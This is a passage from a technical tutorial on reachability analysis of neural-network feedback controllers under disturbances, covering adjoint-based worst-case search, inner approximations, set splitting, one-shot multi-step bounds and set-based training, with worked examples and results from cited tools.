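The theorem requires f and g to be smooth, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires as many independent disturbances as states. W must be convex with a smooth boundary that curves everywhere, like that of a ball or an ellipsoid, and the initial set must be a single point or meet the same conditions as W. A box doesn't qualify because many points on a flat face can be equally far in the chosen direction.

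For a box with half-widths w̄ᵢ in n dimensions, Lew and colleagues use the rounded set

Σ |wᵢ/w̄ᵢ|^λ ≤ 1,

which fits inside the box. Enlarging it by the factor n^(1/λ) gives a set that contains the box. Running the method on both gives one hull inside the true hull and one outside it, apart from the error of using finitely many directions. With two dimensions, the factor is 1.07 for λ = 10 and 1.007 for λ = 100. With twelve, it is 1.28 and 1.025. For a linear loop that starts from a known state, the two hulls differ by exactly this factor.

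If there are fewer disturbances than states, the method adds tiny artificial disturbances in the missing directions. The resulting hull is slightly too large to be an inner estimate. Simulating the original loop without the artificial part of each disturbance gives reachable states again.

### The test on a neural loop

Lew and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator and small network from Everett and colleagues (2021), but replaced each ReLU with a smooth version called Softplus. The initial set was an ellipse, the disturbance set was a disc of radius 0.07, and the horizon was 4 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds.

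Lew and colleagues computed the hulls using 1,000 directions, then simulated the loop with 100,000 random disturbance samples at each time step. Every trajectory stayed inside the hulls. In a separate comparison with a reference made from 10,000 directions, the method was orders of magnitude more accurate than the hull of random trajectories, which fell far short of the true boundary after only 16 steps.

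Reach-LP, which bounds the network and the plant together, gave much larger sets and failed to show that the loop was stable. It accepts only polytopes, so Lew and colleagues gave it boxes that fit inside the ellipse and the disc. These smaller input sets made its problem easier, so they can't explain why its reachable sets were larger. The test used one disturbance bound and doesn't separate Reach-LP's network error from its box error.

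Lew and colleagues found a similar contrast for the angular velocity of a spacecraft following a planned manoeuvre. Its controller did not use a neural network. An over-approximation based on linearisation was so loose that the manoeuvre seemed as if it might violate its limits, while random simulation clearly underestimated the spread. The adjoint method took 0.35 milliseconds, and random simulation took 0.15 milliseconds.

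*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses the same principle to generate training trajectories that barely avoid violating a constraint. Uniform sampling rarely finds such trajectories.

### Searching for bad trajectories in ReLU loops

The adjoint is still useful when the theorem doesn't apply. Any disturbance sequence within W produces a real trajectory, however one finds it. With a ReLU network, one can simulate the loop, calculate the adjoint backwards using the slopes along that trajectory, update the disturbances and repeat. The result is always a valid inner estimate, but it may be far from the worst case.

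The search can stop far from the true minimum, as the one-neuron brake, u = −max(v, 0), shows. Its next velocity is min(v, 0) + w. Suppose we search for the lowest velocity after 50 steps, starting with w = 0.01 throughout. The velocity is then positive at every step, where the loop's slope is zero, so the adjoint is zero for every disturbance except the last. The search changes only that disturbance and stops at a velocity of −0.01. If it had started with w = −0.01 throughout, it would have found the true minimum of −0.5 immediately. A search in a ReLU loop should therefore start from several different disturbance sequences, including constant disturbances in both directions.

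### Guaranteed inner ranges with RINO

*RINO* (Goubault and Putot, 2022) presents a rigorous alternative to simulation. Its tool computes guaranteed inner and outer ranges for loops with smooth neural controllers, such as sigmoid or tanh networks.

The method relies on bounds on the slope. For example, the function 0.9 sin x is zero at x = 0, and its slope is between 0.79 and 0.9 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. The function is therefore at least 0.79 × 0.5 = 0.395 at x = 0.5 and at most −0.395 at x = −0.5. Since it is continuous, it takes every value between −0.395 and 0.395. It can't go beyond ±0.45, because the slope never exceeds 0.9. The true range is −0.431 to 0.431.

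With several uncertain inputs, the method adds up their contributions, taking each input at its worst value. This avoids the cancellation that spoils random simulation. RINO applies the method to the whole map from the initial state to the final state, which requires bounds on the slopes and on the final state of the central trajectory. The inner range is empty if the uncertainty about the central trajectory is larger than the movement that the smallest slopes guarantee. A slope that may be zero contributes nothing to the inner range.

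Goubault and Putot ran RINO on 14 combinations of benchmark and controller, with 40 state variables in total, and got a non-empty inner range at the final time for 15 of them. These are some of the widths:

| Loop and state | Inner width | Outer width | Share proved real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, position of the lead car | 1.249 | 1.249 | 100% |
| Cruise control, position of the following car | 0.843 | 1.141 | 74% |
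| TORA, tanh controller, second state | 0.0192 | 0.0275 | 70% |
| Mountain car, discrete time, position | 0.095 | 0.188 | 51% |
| B1, sigmoid controller, first state | 0.0131 | 0.0518 | 25% |
| B1, tanh controller, first state | empty | 0.122 | 0% |

B1 is a nonlinear plant with two states. The lead car's range is exact to the printed precision, but its motion doesn't depend on the network.

Even where the share in the last column is low, the rest of the width may still be real. For B1 with the sigmoid controller, Goubault and Putot also simulated sample trajectories, which filled almost the whole outer range of the first state, so the inner range was the loose one. Simulation did well here because only two initial values were uncertain and there was no disturbance. None of the other experiments had a disturbance either, so the results measure only how the initial set spreads.

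Inner ranges for separate state variables don't combine into an inner set. If a loop can reach only the states (s, −s) with s between −1 and 1, each coordinate covers the full range from −1 to 1, but the loop can't reach (1, 1). Goubault and Putot (2023) explain in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* that this happens because each range may rely on different values of the same uncertain inputs. Separate ranges are fine for measuring widths, but not for measuring areas or for proving that the loop reaches a particular state.

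The 2023 method treats disturbances as constant over short time intervals. An inner approximation remains valid if disturbances can vary faster, because they can still stay constant over those intervals. An outer approximation computed this way might miss some reachable states.

Both methods can also compute the set of states that the loop can reach regardless of the disturbance. That set shrinks as W grows, so it is the wrong one for measuring spread. The right set contains every state that the loop can reach from some allowed initial state under some allowed disturbance.

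### Other inner approximations

Wetzlinger and colleagues bound the distance between the computed set and the exact one for linear systems. If no computed state is further than ε from a reachable one, shrinking the computed set by ε on all sides leaves only reachable states. Their tool tightens the computed set and the shrunken one until it can prove the system safe or unsafe. The method relies on a fixed matrix, so it covers a ReLU loop only while no neuron switches.

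*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that trajectories of an undisturbed system can't cross, so the boundary of the initial set becomes the boundary of the reachable set. At each time step, the method encloses the states the boundary can reach, then shrinks an over-approximation of the whole set until it no longer touches that enclosure. To check that the shrunken set lies inside the reachable set, it runs the set's centre backwards in time and confirms that the centre returns to the previous set. The boundary argument fails with disturbances, which can push two trajectories across each other. Errors also accumulate from step to step, but they shrink the inner set instead of enlarging it.

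The most recent work on neural loops with disturbances, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), works backwards from a target. It distinguishes starting states that reach the target under every disturbance from those that reach it under at least one. Without disturbances, the two sets are the same, so any difference between the exact sets is entirely due to W. Part of the difference between computed sets may again be approximation error.

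### Why switching off the disturbance misleads

Running the tool again with W set to zero is a simpler test, but the difference between the two runs can include false growth as well as the disturbance's real effect. In the rotation example, the false growth vanished along with W.

The test also fails when the disturbance and the initial set cause an explosion together. In the threshold model with a = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the set explodes when the initial half-width is 0.15 and the disturbance is 0.004. It doesn't explode if the disturbance is removed, or if the disturbance stays the same and the initial half-width is reduced to 0.14. Removing the disturbance would therefore suggest that the disturbance caused the explosion, while shrinking the initial set would suggest that the initial set did.

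The W = 0 test gives a clear result only if the set still explodes, as CORA's does on the docking problem. In that case, a disturbance isn't necessary for the explosion.

### Changing the tool's settings

Changing how the tool computes the set is more informative, because the true set stays the same. Goubault and Putot ran RINO on B1 with two time steps for the plant. With the tanh controller, reducing the step from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds widened the final range of the second state from 0.051 to 0.220, so at least three quarters of the larger width is overestimation. The network acted every 0.2 seconds in both runs, so the tool didn't have to bound it more often. The extra width probably arose because the tool enclosed the plant's state five times as often.

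For the first state with the sigmoid controller, the computed width was 0.094 with the shorter time step and 0.052 with the longer one, and the inner width was 0.013. The true width is therefore between 0.013 and 0.052, so 45% to 86% of the 0.094 is overestimation.

Two valid enclosures of the same set must overlap, which is worth checking before comparing their widths. For TORA with the tanh controller, RINO's final range for the fourth state runs from 0.307 to 0.332, while Goubault and Putot list a range from 0.492 to 0.524 for Verisig 2.0, another verification tool. These ranges don't overlap, so either the two runs weren't computing the same quantity or at least one result is wrong. Comparing their widths for this state therefore doesn't show which tool is tighter.

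The effect of one setting can also depend on another. With the two-neuron controller, lower lines of slope 0 give the tightest result if the tool bounds the network and the plant separately, but the widest if it bounds them together. A user who chose the slope with separate bounds would have to test it again after switching to bounding them together.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The following order starts with the tests that could make the others unnecessary:

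1. **Fix the problem.** Use the same network, control period, initial set and disturbance model in every run. In particular, decide whether the disturbance may vary over time. If two over-approximations don't overlap, find out why before going any further.
2. **Search for the worst trajectories.** Use the adjoint, constant pushes and the corners of the initial set. If a trajectory breaks the safety rule, the loop is almost certainly unsafe, and a rigorous computation of that trajectory can confirm it. Tighter sets won't help.
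3. **Compare the widths at every step.** If the computed set is hardly wider than the spread of these trajectories, the growth is real, and only a better controller or smaller uncertainties can reduce it. If the ratio between the two widths grows by a steady factor per step, wrapping or dependency loss is likely. If it stays close to 1 for a while and then shoots up, suspect a remainder that grows with the set.
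4. **Set W to zero.** If the set still explodes, look for the cause in the initial set and the computation. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive.
5. **Raise the limit on the zonotope order** until the width stops changing. Any width that disappears was reduction error or a consequence of it. If nothing changes, order reduction is probably not the problem.
6. **Change the set shape or the time step.** Replace boxes with zonotopes or turning frames, or enclose the set less often. If the set gets narrower, wrapping contributed to the width. If a shorter time step makes the set wider, the repeated enclosures cost more than the better approximation gains.
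7. **Tighten the network's relaxation**, and make sure the tool substitutes it into the plant before computing ranges. A narrower set means that part of the width was controller error. If only the substitution helps, the main problem was dependency loss.
8. **Combine the best settings** and repeat steps 5 to 7, since the errors affect each other. For a nonlinear plant, also try a more accurate approximation of the plant.

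If the set gets narrower in steps 5 to 7, part of the earlier width was false. If its width doesn't change, the width may still be partly false, because another error may mask the improvement or both settings may share the same weakness. If a gap remains between the best over-approximation and the worst trajectories found, the over-approximation may be too loose or the simulations may have missed worse trajectories. The most useful next step is to improve whichever has had less effort. For example, a user who has tried ten enclosures but only random simulation may not have found the worst disturbance.

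## Splitting, multi-step analysis and training for verification

Splitting the initial set into pieces, bounding several control steps together, and training the network to be easier to bound each reduce several kinds of false growth, so a user can try them without knowing which kind dominates. Disturbances make splitting much less useful but affect the other two methods less.

### Splitting the initial set

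A tool that splits the initial set analyses each piece separately. If every piece stays safe, so does the whole loop. Splitting helps because narrower sets have smaller remainders and relaxation errors.

Splitting can also remove a network's relaxation error completely. The two-neuron controller u = −0.5 max(x, 0) + 0.5 max(−x, 0) needs error bands on the interval from −1 to 1, but splitting the interval at 0 removes them because neither neuron switches inside either half.

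The drawback of splitting is that cutting each of n coordinates into p parts gives pⁿ pieces, so tools try to split only where it helps. With recursive splitting, a tool first tries to verify the whole set and then divides only the pieces it can't verify. The algorithm in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) keeps separate symbols for the initial uncertainty and for approximation errors. It uses the influence of the initial symbols to choose which coordinate to cut next, and the influence of the error symbols to assess how good each enclosure is.

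### Why small pieces don't stay small

A disturbance widens every piece again at every step. In the two-neuron example, with the plant x' = x + u + w and a disturbance of |w| ≤ 0.01, the right half of the interval becomes [−0.01, 0.51] after one step. Both neurons now switch inside this piece, so the relaxation error returns, at about ±0.005. The loop also keeps pulling all the pieces towards zero, where they overlap, so the tool computes nearly the same set many times.

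Splitting the initial set, however finely, can't remove the false growth that the disturbance causes. In the earlier loop that turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8, boxing multiplies the width by 1.131 at every step. Without a disturbance, an initial square of half-width 0.1 grows to a box of half-width 48 after 50 steps, and cutting the square into about 230,000 pieces would reduce each piece's final half-width to 0.1. With a disturbance of 0.01 in each coordinate, every piece ends with a half-width of at least 36.4, even if it started as a single point.

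The threshold model with a = 0.9 and c = 0.5 behaves similarly. Suppose the initial set has half-width 0.5 and each piece follows the model's recursion. At a disturbance of 0.004, the unsplit set explodes, but if it is split into four pieces of half-width 0.125, they all settle because they are below the limit of 0.145. At 0.006, even a set that starts as a single point explodes, so a tool that kept splitting the initial set would never finish.

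### Splitting the disturbance and merging the pieces

The tool could also split W, but the disturbance can come from a different part of W at each step. With m parts and k steps, there are mᵏ sequences to analyse. Two parts over 20 steps give 1,048,576 sequences. If the disturbance has three components and the tool halves each one, there are eight parts per step and about 10¹⁸ sequences over the same 20 steps. Only a constant disturbance avoids this growth, because it stays in the same part of W at every step, leaving m cases to analyse.

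The tool can keep the number of pieces down by merging them after each step and splitting the merged set again. This works well for the loop x(k+1) = 0.9 sin(x(k)) + w(k) with a disturbance of at most 0.02, where the tangent with a global curvature bound made the computed set explode. Starting from a known state, the long-run half-widths are:

| Pieces at each step | Computed half-width |
|---|---|
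| 1 | explodes |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.20 |

The true half-width is 0.19. The tool never handles more than four pieces at a time, whatever the horizon.

Merging loses nothing here because the state is a single number and the pieces form an interval. With more coordinates, merging the pieces into one box brings back the wrapping effect. For the rotating loop, the box around all the mapped pieces is the same as the box around the mapped whole, so re-splitting would not help. A tool could instead merge the pieces into the cells of a fixed grid, which follows the shape of the set better. But a grid with 20 cells per coordinate has 160,000 cells for four coordinates and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve.

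### Bounding several steps together

*ReachLipBnB* (2022) notes that almost all methods work recursively, one step at a time. A one-shot analysis instead chains k copies of the loop into a single computation and bounds its output directly. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) includes disturbances by taking as inputs the initial state x(0) and a separate disturbance for each step, w(0), …, w(k−1).

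When the loop is linear and X₀ and W are boxes, one-shot analysis gives the exact range of every coordinate because it multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, as POLAR does with its symbolic remainders. For the rotating loop, it would give the true half-width after 50 steps, 0.059, instead of 36.4.

Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot bounds are never looser than recursive ones for a large class of network verifiers. These verifiers replace each neuron with constraints and maximise the output over all values that satisfy them. The one-shot problem links the constraints for all k copies. The recursive analysis allows every solution of that problem and others, because it can restart each step from any point in the last box, including points that no trajectory reaches. The proof requires that the constraints for different neurons share no auxiliary variables. Linear programming,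 exact mixed-integer methods and CROWN's backward pass meet this condition.

Chen and colleagues also found a counterexample outside this class. They trained a ReLU network to imitate an oscillator and bounded the network by carrying linear bounds forwards through its layers instead of backwards. After two steps, the one-shot bounds were looser than the recursive ones.

One-shot analysis doesn't narrow the neurons' error bands. For the two-neuron controller with parallel lines, one step shrinks the set to 75% of its original width, and two steps bounded together shrink it to 56.25%, which is 0.75². The recursive analysis gives the same result because storing a one-dimensional set as an interval loses no information.

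### The cost of a longer computation

CROWN's computing time grows with the square of the number of layers, so bounding 50 copies of a network as one chain takes about 50 times as long as bounding them one by one. Computing time can rise much faster for exact methods, where each undecided neuron in each copy may add a binary variable.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole system without disturbances, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate the whole closed loop. With linear programming, the recursive boxes became too loose within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. Computing the first eight steps took 161.3 seconds with the one-shot method and 3.1 seconds with the recursive method.

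A second experiment added a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each state. The one-shot bounds were again tighter, but both methods became too loose to use after three steps. The drop from 30 steps to three can't be attributed to the disturbance alone, because the networks, the initial set and the verifier also changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the short horizon to the verifier, which used backward linear bounds, a weaker relaxation than linear programming. But some of the growth in the bounds reflected real growth in the reachable set, since the pole's angle started within ±0.025 radians and the disturbance could move it twice that far in a single step.

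### When to enclose the set again

A tool that can't afford to bound the whole horizon at once can bound a few steps together, enclose the result in a box and continue from there. Linear loops show how much this helps under a disturbance. For the double integrator with the feedback u = −0.04p − 0.4v and a disturbance of at most 0.01 on the velocity, the position's long-run half-width, measured whenever the tool forms a new box, is:

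| Steps bounded together | Half-width of position |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | grows without limit |
| 4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.25 (exact) |

Bounding ten steps together removes most of the false growth, and going beyond 20 brings almost no further improvement. By then, the loop's state barely depends on where it started, so the shape of the last box hardly matters.

For neural loops, the best number of steps is harder to predict because it also depends on how long each computation takes. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, choose it automatically under a time budget. Their algorithm first bounds one step from the initial set, then two, then three, and so on. After each computation, it estimates whether enough time remains to do a longer one and still finish the horizon. If not, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly equal length, since a short last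 jump could leave the final set loose. The long computations at the start also reduce early errors, which have the most time to grow.

Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on a pendulum, TORA and a car with two different controllers. They compared the volumes of the computed boxes, added up over all steps, with those of boxes around a million simulated samples. For the car with a 100-neuron controller, the results were:

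| Method | Volume ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10 s |
| Jump lengths chosen by hand | 4.90 | 400 s |
| Automatic jump lengths | 3.89 | 117 s |

Across the four problems, the automatic method reached errors similar to those of the hand-tuned one in 20 to 70% less time. A larger budget usually gave tighter sets, but not always. The time estimates can also be wrong, because they assume computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, while in the worst case it grows exponentially.

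None of these problems included a disturbance. Adding one would be straightforward in principle, since each step within a jump would only need its own extra inputs. But those inputs would make each computation larger, and the wider sets would leave more neurons undecided, so the same computing budget would probably allow only shorter jumps.

### A hundred steps with a disturbance at every step

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) show in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that one-shot analysis can handle long horizons with disturbances if the network is small enough. They take a fixed path from a motion planner that is far too large to verify, such as a diffusion model, and verify only a small network that keeps the robot close to that path.

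The controllers for the loops below had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The tool bounded all 100 steps together, with a new disturbance at every step:

| Loop | Initial range | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | ±1.5 in position | not split | 101 s |
| Planar quadcopter, 6 states | ±0.15 in position | 4 | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter, 12 states | ±0.1 in position | 4 | 2,153 s |

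In each case, the computed sets avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. For the unicycle, the disturbance was at most 0.05 in each position coordinate and 0.025 in a third state. The computation had 300 uncertain disturbance inputs but only two uncertain initial coordinates. Splitting each disturbance input in half would have produced 2³⁰⁰ cases. The one-shot analysis did not split the disturbances, although it still had to split the initial set into a few pieces for the quadcopters.

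The method failed for larger networks. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed bounded. The tool had removed the repeated enclosures, but the relaxation errors of a large network over many steps were enough to cause this growth.

The computed set also grew out of bounds when the initial set was large and the controller had to steer every state onto the same path. Nath and colleagues divided the initial set into a grid and gave each cell its own path, so each controller only has to correct small deviations. Unlike ordinary splitting, this changes the feedback loop and therefore the trajectories.

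### Training on sets

Ordinary training adjusts a network using individual inputs and outputs. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, train it on small sets of inputs instead. For each training example, the method does the following:

1. Surround the input with a box of radius ε.
2. Compute a zonotope that encloses all the network's outputs for that box.
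3. Penalise both the error at the zonotope's centre and the zonotope's size.
4. Adjust the weights using a set of gradients, in which each possible output has its own gradient. The size penalty pulls the outputs towards the centre.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this to controllers that learn from rewards. Their method trains two networks, an actor that chooses the control input and a critic that predicts the total reward. The critic's loss is

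½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(diameter),

where c is the centre of its output set, y is the target value and η sets the weight of the size penalty. The actor can be penalised for the size of its own output set, the size of the critic's, or a mixture of both. A cheaper version uses sets only for the actor.

Adversarial training, by contrast, uses individual perturbations that an attack algorithm finds. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, it made controllers more resistant to the same kind of attack but didn't improve the performance that CORA could guarantee over all perturbations.

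Wendl and colleagues provide direct evidence that set-based training helps under disturbances, because they tested their controllers with uncertainty added to the state at every time step. CORA could verify the set-trained controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than it could for the others. On a quadrotor that moves only vertically, the benefit extended beyond the perturbation radius of 0.1 used in training. At 0.15, the controller from the version of set-based training that needs less computation still had a much smaller computed set than the standard controller.

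The more robust controllers can perform worse when perturbations are small or absent. The vertical quadrotor, for example, reached its goal more slowly. Training also takes longer. On a robot navigation task, ten epochs took 2.35 seconds with standard training, 4.35 seconds with sets for the actor only and 12.43 seconds with sets for both networks. The trained controller still needs verification, because training does not provide formal guarantees.

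### The Navigation benchmark

ARCH-COMP includes a navigation task designed to compare a standard controller with a set-trained one. A robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle and has to be near the origin after six seconds, or 30 control steps. The plant, initial set and network size are the same for both controllers, and there is no disturbance. These are the 2026 results that Sasaki and colleagues report:

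| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, recursive splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax, continuous feedback | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller. The training used zonotopes, but it also helped CROWN-Reach, which encloses the network with linear bounds instead. Wendl and colleagues got similar results in their own comparison, which also included NNV. NNV verified the set-trained controller in 32 minutes and failed to verify the standard one.

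### Does the real spread shrink too?

The two navigation controllers have different true reachable sets, so less over-approximation may not be the only reason the proofs are easier. Wendl and colleagues note that penalising the size of the enclosure during training shrinks both the true output set and the enclosure's excess over it.

For example, training could replace the two-neuron controller with u = 1 − 0.5 max(x + 2, 0), which also equals −0.5x for states between −1 and 1. Its single neuron never switches in that range, so the relaxation error disappears while the true reachable set stays the same.

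Training could also shrink the output set by weakening the controller to u = −0.25x, but this would widen the true spread of the state. With the plant x' = x + u + w and a disturbance of at most 0.01, the true long-run half-width would double from 0.02 to 0.04. A small set of control inputs is therefore not always desirable, because a controller has to respond differently to different states to bring them together. The reward term in training has to keep the controller from becoming too weak.

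Weaker feedback can also cancel the benefit of smaller errors. In the threshold model, if the training raised a from 0.9 to 0.95, the curvature or relaxation error c would have to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the threshold the same.

The navigation results show evidence of both effects. In the competition, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the standard controller safe, so JuliaReach's failure on it came from false growth. But in a version with perturbed states, Wendl and colleagues found trajectories of the standard controller that hit the obstacle, so no tighter enclosure could have proved it safe. CORA could verify the set-trained controller in that version, so the training must have either reduced the real spread or moved the trajectories further from the obstacle.

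Choosing a smaller network can make the true reachable sets larger. When Nath and colleagues varied the size of their tracking controller, larger networks followed the path more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed sets were larger. A designer who picks the smaller network to get a proof may therefore have to accept a larger true reachable set. The designer could estimate how much larger by using the adjoint to search for the worst trajectories of both networks.
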